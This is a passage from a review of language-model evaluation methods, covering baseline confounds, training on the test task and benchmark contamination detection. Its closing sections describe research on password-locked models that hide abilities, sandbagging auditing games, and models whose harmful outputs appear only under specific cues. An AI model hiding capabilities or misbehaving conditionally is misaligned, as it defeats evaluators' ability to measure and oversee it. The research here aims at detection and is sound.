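In the notation above, many of these papers reported S(w₀, c₁, m, e) and S(w₁, c₁, m, e), both measured from a poor starting state. Chandak and colleagues took S(w₀, c₂, m, e) from other sources, but they did not have the fourth score, S(w₁, c₂, m, e). That score matters because a better set-up might also have raised the trained model's result. If it had raised both models' scores by 15 points, the gain from training would be unchanged. The comparison therefore shows that the evidence for many of the gains was weak, but not that the gains were zero.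 Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release trained weights and individual answers, which would let others measure the missing score.

Shao and colleagues repeated the training with different prompts, and three of them led to similar final scores. Before training, the model had scored 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% with these prompts. The gain from training must have been about 14 points smaller with the prompt that scored highest before training than with the one that scored lowest. But they tested each model with the prompt they had used to train it, so the results don't show how a model trained with one prompt would do with another.

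*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traces much of the low baseline to Qwen's official chat template, the formatting that software puts around each message. The template substantially lowered the untrained model's score, and training with random or incorrect rewards then raised it to roughly the level the model had reached without the template.

### Whether the training adds skills

Shao and colleagues interpret their results as support for the idea that such training brings out abilities the model already has. They limit this interpretation to the amounts of computing power common in open-source research, so it may not hold for the much larger training runs of leading companies. In a February 2026 revision, they add that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models need not mean the models became more capable.

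The random-reward results don't establish that correct rewards only bring out existing abilities, because two kinds of training can reach similar scores in different ways. With correct rewards, the share of answers containing code rose at first and later fell, while the model's reasoning in ordinary language improved. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage on the 2025 questions from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. These questions appeared after the models' release, and the other rewards changed the score on them by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The figures are rough because there were only 30 questions, but they suggest that the model learned something from correct rewards that it could apply to new problems.

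In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) link the field's conflicting results to how well a model suits the task before training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides direct evidence that the starting model matters. Its experiments trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same answers with random rewards, and one version changed more than the other. A gain therefore depends on the starting model as well as the training.

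*Probe with Participation Trophies* proposes testing for dormant capability by training a model with random rewards and measuring how much it improves. Since random rewards don't indicate which answers are right, this would help separate eliciting a capability from teaching it. However, the input also matters. When the training prompts were strings of random tokens, the outcome differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction came with them.

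### Training on the test task

Comparing models from different developers is harder because all of their training differs. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examine one such difference, training on the test task. A developer does this when it uses knowledge of the kind of test to shape the training, for instance by including many multiple-choice questions. It doesn't need any of the actual test questions, and the researchers regard the practice as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

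They tested 56 base models, which have had only the initial training on large amounts of text. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + noise

Here A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, and r is the score from guessing. Accuracy starts to rise above r once log C passes cₑ, and α is how steeply it rises. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal computing power.

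The newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the same data for each type of task. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The gap on each benchmark fell to half a point, which was not statistically significant.

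They checked the explanation by deliberately creating such a gap. Fine-tuning a group of older models on this data gave them an advantage over the originals of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When both groups then received further fine-tuning, the advantage shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

A second check changed only the format of the questions. In the "cloze" format, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the software picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

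| Benchmark | Size of the gap, cloze | Size of the gap, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points |

When each model is tested with both prompt formats, the newer models outperform the older ones only in the multiple-choice format. They seem to have become better at multiple-choice tests without knowing much more. Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation, because memorisation should have helped in both formats.

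### Whether equal training changes what is measured

One objection to the remedy is that it measures w′, the model after fine-tuning, instead of w. A customer who will use the model as it is wants to know the score of w, and a newer model that has already learned to handle multiple-choice questions is more useful to them.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply that it is fairer to give every model the same preparation, because nobody can reliably detect or prevent training on the test task. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, at an altitude of 2,340 metres, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban such training, and it became normal for everyone. The researchers also point out that people rarely use base models without adapting them first, so the score after adaptation is more relevant.

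This is a good reply for someone choosing a base model to build on, but it is less convincing as evidence about what earlier training did. Similar scores after the same fine-tuning don't show that the newer models had learned nothing extra beforehand. The fine-tuning for GSM8K contained about 200 million tokens of mathematics and could have taught the older models skills that the newer ones already had. The conclusion is safer for MMLU, where the fine-tuning questions came from other benchmarks and the gap also nearly disappeared in the cloze format without any extra training.

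Another problem is that the score can depend on which data the model is fine-tuned on. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. The model first trains on that example to learn the format. It then trains on the benchmark's questions without the answers, and gets a reward when its answer matches the majority of its attempts. The choice of example changed the result by less than 1%.

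Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several models that other researchers had built by training it further. The further-trained models' reported lead over the base model averaged 27 points, but it almost vanished after all the models received the same preparation. Since the method supplies only one correct answer, it can't have taught the base model much mathematics directly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the outputs of a stronger model, kept its lead, so its training probably did add something.

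This may not extend to all models. The preparation combines two methods that Shao and colleagues had found to work well on Qwen models but often do nothing for others. Wang and Heckel report that the gap narrowed similarly for some Llama models. But if the preparation fails to bring out what a base model can do, a large gap will remain, and a tester could wrongly attribute it to new skills.

All of these comparisons used models with open weights, which anyone can keep and fine-tune. With a closed model, an outside tester can usually only compare two released versions, which may differ by a great deal of training. A crossed comparison can measure the combined effect of that training with each prompt, but can't show which part of the training caused it. The tester also needs the company to keep the older version available.

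## What answers show about the data a model was trained on

Outsiders usually can't read a model's training data, so they try to infer from its answers what the data contained. In contamination through training data, the data includes a benchmark's questions and answers, so a high score may reflect recall instead of the skill the benchmark is meant to test. A reset can remove an answer that an agent found during a test, but not one stored in the model's weights.

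"The model has seen the test" can mean that its training data contained the exact test items or only similar ones. Testers also often want to claim that the data contained neither, and each of these three claims needs different evidence.

| Claim about the training data | Evidence that would support it | How the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|
| It contained these exact items | The model reproduces or favours details that it could hardly have got elsewhere | The details were in the prompt, were easy to guess or also appear in other texts |
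| It contained similar items | A search of the data finds equivalent items, or the score falls when the task changes slightly | The search counts mere resemblance, or the changed task is simply harder |
| It did not contain them | A thorough search of all the data finds nothing, or the items were secret or didn't exist until after training | The search misses paraphrases, or the stated end date of the data is wrong |

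The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists intermediate cases, in which a model has seen a solution template, a description of the benchmark or repeated public discussion of it, and concludes that no single detection method covers every type of exposure.

### The order of the questions

A benchmark is usually a public file with its questions in some order. If the order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file has no reason to find it more probable than any other order. A model trained on the file may well do so, because training on a text makes each part of it more likely to follow the part before. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

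1. Join the questions and answers in their published order and compute the log-probability that the model gives the whole text. This is the sum of log p_w(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) over all its tokens.
2. Shuffle the questions m times and do the same for each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffled versions that are more probable than the published one. Call this number k.
4. Calculate p = (k + 1)/(m + 1).

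If the published order ranks first against 999 shuffles, k = 0 and p = 1/1000. If the model never saw the file, all 1,000 orders are equivalent, so the published order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

This p-value is not the probability that the model is clean. Suppose one model in 20 has seen the file, and the published order ranks first for 80% of those that have. A first-place ranking then raises the probability of contamination from 5% to about 98%.

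The key assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every order of the questions was equally likely before publication. It fails if the questions are numbered, sorted by topic or arranged so that near-duplicates are adjacent. A model could then give the published order a higher probability without having been trained on it. Oren and colleagues suspected that the assumption fails for at least 14 of MMLU's files. They ask benchmark creators to shuffle their questions before publication and to say that they did. The tester also needs the probabilities the model gives to a supplied text, which not every company's service reveals.

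If exchangeability holds, the result is a record in the sense of the previous section. For fine-tuning, a tester can establish the ready state by running the old weights. For a model's original training, no earlier version could already answer the questions, so the tester relies on the symmetry between orders instead. This symmetry determines how the ranks would be distributed for an unexposed model, so the tester doesn't need to have one.

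With m shuffles, the simple version can't produce a p-value below 1/(m + 1), so reaching a very small p-value requires a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also cut the file into segments, compare each segment's published order with the average of its shuffled versions, and test whether the mean difference is above zero.

To check that this works, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text containing ten planted test sets, mostly of about 1,000 questions. The three sets planted once gave p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, so the test did not detect them. All seven sets planted 10 or more times gave p-values below one in ten billion. In another experiment, the test began to detect sets planted around four times.

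Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value, 0.001, was for Mistral 7B on the easier part of ARC, the school science test. With 31 results, a value that low would turn up by chance about 3% of the time, and they rightly call it borderline. As a control, they ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical literature, and got no significant results.

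*MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the same test to several 7-billion-parameter models, using multilingual datasets that include XQUAD, and reported contamination in all but one of the models. But XQUAD has several questions about each passage. If its file groups them by passage, their order is not arbitrary, and a low p-value wouldn't show that the model was trained on the dataset.

### Whether one text was in the data

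The ordering test needs a whole dataset, whereas membership inference tries to determine whether a single text was in the training data. It usually relies on the model's loss on the text, which is low when the model predicts the text well. A low loss alone is weak evidence, since a model can also predict a clichéd text well without having been trained on it.

What matters is the false-positive rate, the probability that the method would accuse a model trained without the text:

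false-positive rate = P(loss on x is below the threshold | the model was trained without x)

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should judge membership inference methods by how many training examples they detect at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Most earlier methods did poorly by this standard.

In a laboratory, researchers can measure the rate by training many models with and without x. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that outsiders can't do this for a commercial model, because they don't know the rest of its training data, and even if they did, retraining a large model would cost far too much. Outsiders therefore have no comparable model trained without x, and Zhang and colleagues argue that each of the usual substitutes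 is flawed.

One substitute is to measure the loss on texts written after the training data was collected. These may mention new events or differ in style, which makes them less predictable whether or not x was in the data. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference, but then the method works only for texts from that period. It also fails if the company copied the source long before the official cutoff.

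A deeper problem is that comparison texts can give the wrong false-positive rate, as Zhang and colleagues show with a toy case. Suppose half of all models trained without x happen to have a low loss on it, while no model has a low loss on the comparison texts. The comparison would then put the false-positive rate at zero when it is actually 50%.

Another substitute is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but this can't correct for the way publication changes the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have picked "Leo Osborne". A model trained without the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction about the character.

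Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that methods which correctly identify a training example also frequently flag very similar examples that were not in the training data. A method can therefore mistake exposure to similar texts for exposure to the text itself.

### Ways around the missing comparison

Zhang and colleagues recommend planting something random before publication. A newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to the hidden code of each article. To test a model later, it would rank all the possible numbers by the model's loss and see where the real one comes. For any given model, at most k of N possible strings can rank in the top k. If the real string was chosen at random and the model wasn't trained on it, then

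false-positive rate ≤ k/N

If the real number ranks among the first 1,000 of a billion, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. The ordering test uses essentially the same logic, with the order of the questions as the random choice. A meaningless hidden string, often called a canary, also avoids the Harry Potter problem, because nobody will write about it.

A publisher can also watermark the text by slightly favouring a secret, random list of words, and later check whether the model favours them too. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which such a signal was detectable when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Both methods work only if planned in advance, so they help little with the many benchmarks already online.

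Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, instead propose a method that limits the expected share of flagged texts that were not in the training data. This would be useful to an auditor with thousands of texts to check. But limiting errors across a collection is weaker than showing that a particular text was in the data, and the method would presumably still need reliable examples of texts that were not.

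Zhang and colleagues accept long verbatim reproduction of already published material as evidence that a model was trained on it. The output should be at least about 50 tokens long and hard to guess, and the prompt should be short or unrelated. A model that was not trained on such a passage would have almost no chance of producing it.

### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a search for this kind of evidence in four base models. The prompt contained a few solved examples and one test question. After the model answered, the software let it keep writing and compared the output with the rest of the test set. An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt.

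The table shows what percentage of the test set leaked for six of the 20 benchmarks. HumanEval contains short programming problems, OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions, and WinoGrande contains sentences with a missing word.

| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | Hy3-preview | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 73.8 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 6.1 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
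| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| GPQA | 34.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WinoGrande | 14.4 | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.7 |

ERNIE often wrote out the test items that came next, in their published order. In one HumanEval problem, it reproduced the original misspelling "examble". This is strong evidence that its training data contained the exact items, because a model working out a solution independently would be unlikely to make the same typing error.

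WinoGrande is an exception because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that reads one can often construct the other. All four models reproduced similar amounts of WinoGrande, including the two that reproduced little from other datasets. The paper therefore doesn't count these matches as evidence that a model was trained on it.

It is harder to determine how much the leaks raised the scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes an "Anti-Hack" score, which marks every leaked item wrong. With this scoring, ERNIE's average falls from 85.2 to 68.6, and it drops from first to last among the four. But the score assumes that the model couldn't have solved any leaked item without the leak. On GSM8K, ERNIE's Anti-Hack score is 17.2%, but only about 20% of the items weren't leaked, so it solved around 86% of those, compared with 91.2% overall. On OpenBookQA, it solved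 about 97% of the unleaked items, compared with 98.6% overall.

The model may also have seen the remaining items in training, since the search counts only what it happened to write out. We therefore can't conclude that ERNIE would have scored 86% without the leak. The figures do show that the Anti-Hack score is a deliberately harsh minimum, and that proof of exposure doesn't measure how much the exposure affected the score.

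### What frontier models knew about SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination in GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the official fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to elicit evidence that the tested model had been trained on the task. All three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

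Because GPT-5 knew the answers, it could have revealed them in its prompts. OpenAI had a second model check the strongest cases for this, but the published examples still aren't equally strong evidence. Gemini's prompt identified the task only by its number, and the model returned the fix with the correct line numbers. GPT-5.2's prompt included a hint that the program shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Much of the fix follows from that hint, although the model also added a check for a missing password, which is part of the official fix.

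OpenAI found further evidence about training data in 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A model without that knowledge would almost certainly have failed, so the pass is evidence that GPT-5.2 had it. But OpenAI traces the knowledge to the software's release notes, which could be in a model's training data even if the benchmark is not.

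OpenAI doesn't say what share of the tasks were contaminated, and it didn't compare its results with those of a model known to be clean. Its evidence that "at least some" tasks were in the training data is convincing, particularly the Gemini example. Its claim that better scores increasingly reflect exposure is plausible, but OpenAI didn't measure this in its search.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same search on that benchmark found fewer and milder cases and no complete fix. OpenAI reports that frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise could come from better models, exposure to the tasks in training, or both.

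### Colours that the prompt did not mention

The two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of coloured grid puzzles, which ARC Prize sends to language models as grids of digits. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC Prize uses these colours to display the puzzles, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) take this as strong evidence that ARC material was well represented in the training data.

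The inference compares two probabilities:

P(these colours | trained on ARC material, c) / P(these colours | not trained on it, c)

A model that matched ten colours to the ten digits at random would have only a 1 in 90 chance of getting two given digits right. A model that had never seen ARC would also be unlikely to mention colours at all, so the ratio is large. But if c had included a colour key, any competent model would have used it, and the ratio would be close to one. The same sentence in the transcript would then be almost no evidence about the training data.

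A tester therefore needs the full prompt, including tool descriptions, earlier messages and anything the service adds, to interpret the transcript. ARC Prize knows what it sent because it wrote its own harness, but someone who saw only a screenshot of the model's reasoning would not know what the model had been sent.

The colours also don't show that the model had seen the test puzzles. ARC Prize publishes hundreds of training puzzles, which are enough to teach a model the colour code. Chollet and colleagues claim only that a model trained on many public puzzles can do better on private ones of the same kind. They can't tell whether this happened by accident or on purpose, or how much it raised the score.

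*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a similar case in Terminal-Bench. The instructions for one task, writing a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, don't specify how high or low the voices may go. When prompted to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Typical ranges for choral voices are common knowledge, so a model might guess some of them. A comparison with the earlier Kimi K3 is more persuasive because, while solving 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules in nine and K3 did so in one. A model identified these cases, so a few may be wrong.

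### Rewritten and similar items

Testers can also compare scores on old items with scores on changed or newly written ones. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed versions, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%.

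The changed tasks may also be harder. To separate the two explanations, a tester would need a model that never saw the originals:

excess drop = (old − new) for the suspected model − (old − new) for the unexposed model

If an unexposed model also lost 13 points, DeepSeek's drop would not be evidence of familiarity. Such a model may be hard to find, which is the problem Zhang and colleagues identify in membership inference. Comparing models still helps. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that scores fell and rankings changed on MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU rebuilt to avoid contamination. Harder questions could explain lower scores across all models, but they explain a change in rankings less easily.

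A lower score on changed tasks can't show whether a model was trained on the original items or on many others like them. The best evidence that training data contains similar items comes from models whose data is public. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched about 260 GB of Olmo 3's training data, including a 1% sample of its initial training text. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are worded differently from a test item but would teach a model to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces.

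A model judged whether each candidate was a duplicate. Compared with human labels, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. With 100 candidates per problem, that rate would produce at least one false match for nearly every problem, so the totals depend heavily on a stricter second check by another model. This second check seems to have worked reasonably well, since otherwise the CodeForces figure would also have been close to 100%.

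No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates, because such filters mostly detect matching strings of text.

Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half without duplicates. Training on other texts that resembled the puzzles barely changed the score. When duplicates made up 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers estimate for real data, accuracy on unseen puzzles still rose by 10 to 11 points.

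So a model can gain from contamination on items it never saw in any form, and comparing "seen" with "unseen" items in one benchmark would miss this. Whether the gain is a real skill depends on how far it extends to other benchmarks. Accuracy didn't rise on a related detective benchmark, which suggests the model had learned the style of MuSR more than reasoning in general. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that benchmark, so it may have been too hard to show an improvement.

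### Why finding nothing shows little

A negative result is informative only if the method would probably have detected existing contamination. Suppose a test detects 10% of contaminated models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If the probability of contamination was 50% before the test, a negative result lowers it only to about 49%. The ordering test performs roughly this poorly for a file that appeared once in the training data.

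HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's problems with more thorough tests. ERNIE recited 96% of HumanEval but only 6% of HumanEval+. The model had plainly seen the problems, so the low figure presumably reflects differences between the two sets' reference solutions or wording. A tester who had searched only for HumanEval+ would have found little sign that the model had seen the problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns that even a count of zero doesn't show that the data was clean.

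Training can also have an effect that appears only when the context contains a particular cue. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A tester without the password would see only the weak answers and could easily conclude that the training had never included good ones. In the notation used so far, the tester could measure S(w, c, m, e) for many values of c and still miss the effect of the training, because it appears only when c includes the password.

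Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. For programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Weak demonstrations recovered less, no matter how many were used. Reinforcement learning, which requires only a way to recognise good answers, often worked too. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

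Abilities hidden by these locks may be easier to recover than abilities that become hidden in other ways. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect the locks, and they found that small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Deliberate underperformance could also depend on a model's context in a more complicated way than a password lock does.

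Fine-tuned behaviour can depend on context without anyone intending it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on data in which 10% of the examples were insecure code. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers in a standard evaluation, but gave some when the prompt contained a coding cue that resembled the training data. Such cues can be hard to predict. For example, one trained persona came back when the prompt told the model never to adopt an unexpected character.

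*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) controlled for such effects by testing a model with the same four prompts before and after it was fine-tuned on risky advice. One prompt was ordinary, and the other three contained cues from the training, such as a statement that the model was in "quarantine mode". Before the fine-tuning, all four prompts gave the same rate of bad answers, 0% on one set of questions and 2% on another. Afterwards, the rate was higher with each of the three cues than with the ordinary prompt. The cues alone therefore didn't cause the behaviour, and testing only the ordinary prompt would have understated what the training had done.

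Researchers can measure how often a detection method misses such effects by testing it on models whose training they know. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team builds some models that underperform under certain conditions and some that don't, and another team has to tell them apart. The second team can lose by missing a hidden ability or by wrongly flagging an ordinary model, so it can't succeed by flagging everything. Like the test sets that Oren and colleagues planted, these models provide known answers to check a method against. A method that works on them may still miss cases that nobody thought to build.

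The strongest evidence that a model was not trained on certain items comes from outside the model. If people wrote the items after its training ended, the training data can't have contained them. But the tester has to trust the stated cutoff date, and Zhang and colleagues note that official cutoffs can be inaccurate and that some later training may use newer data. Keeping items secret also helps, but the protection weakens as testers use them. ARC Prize warns that its semi-private puzzles carry some risk of leaking.
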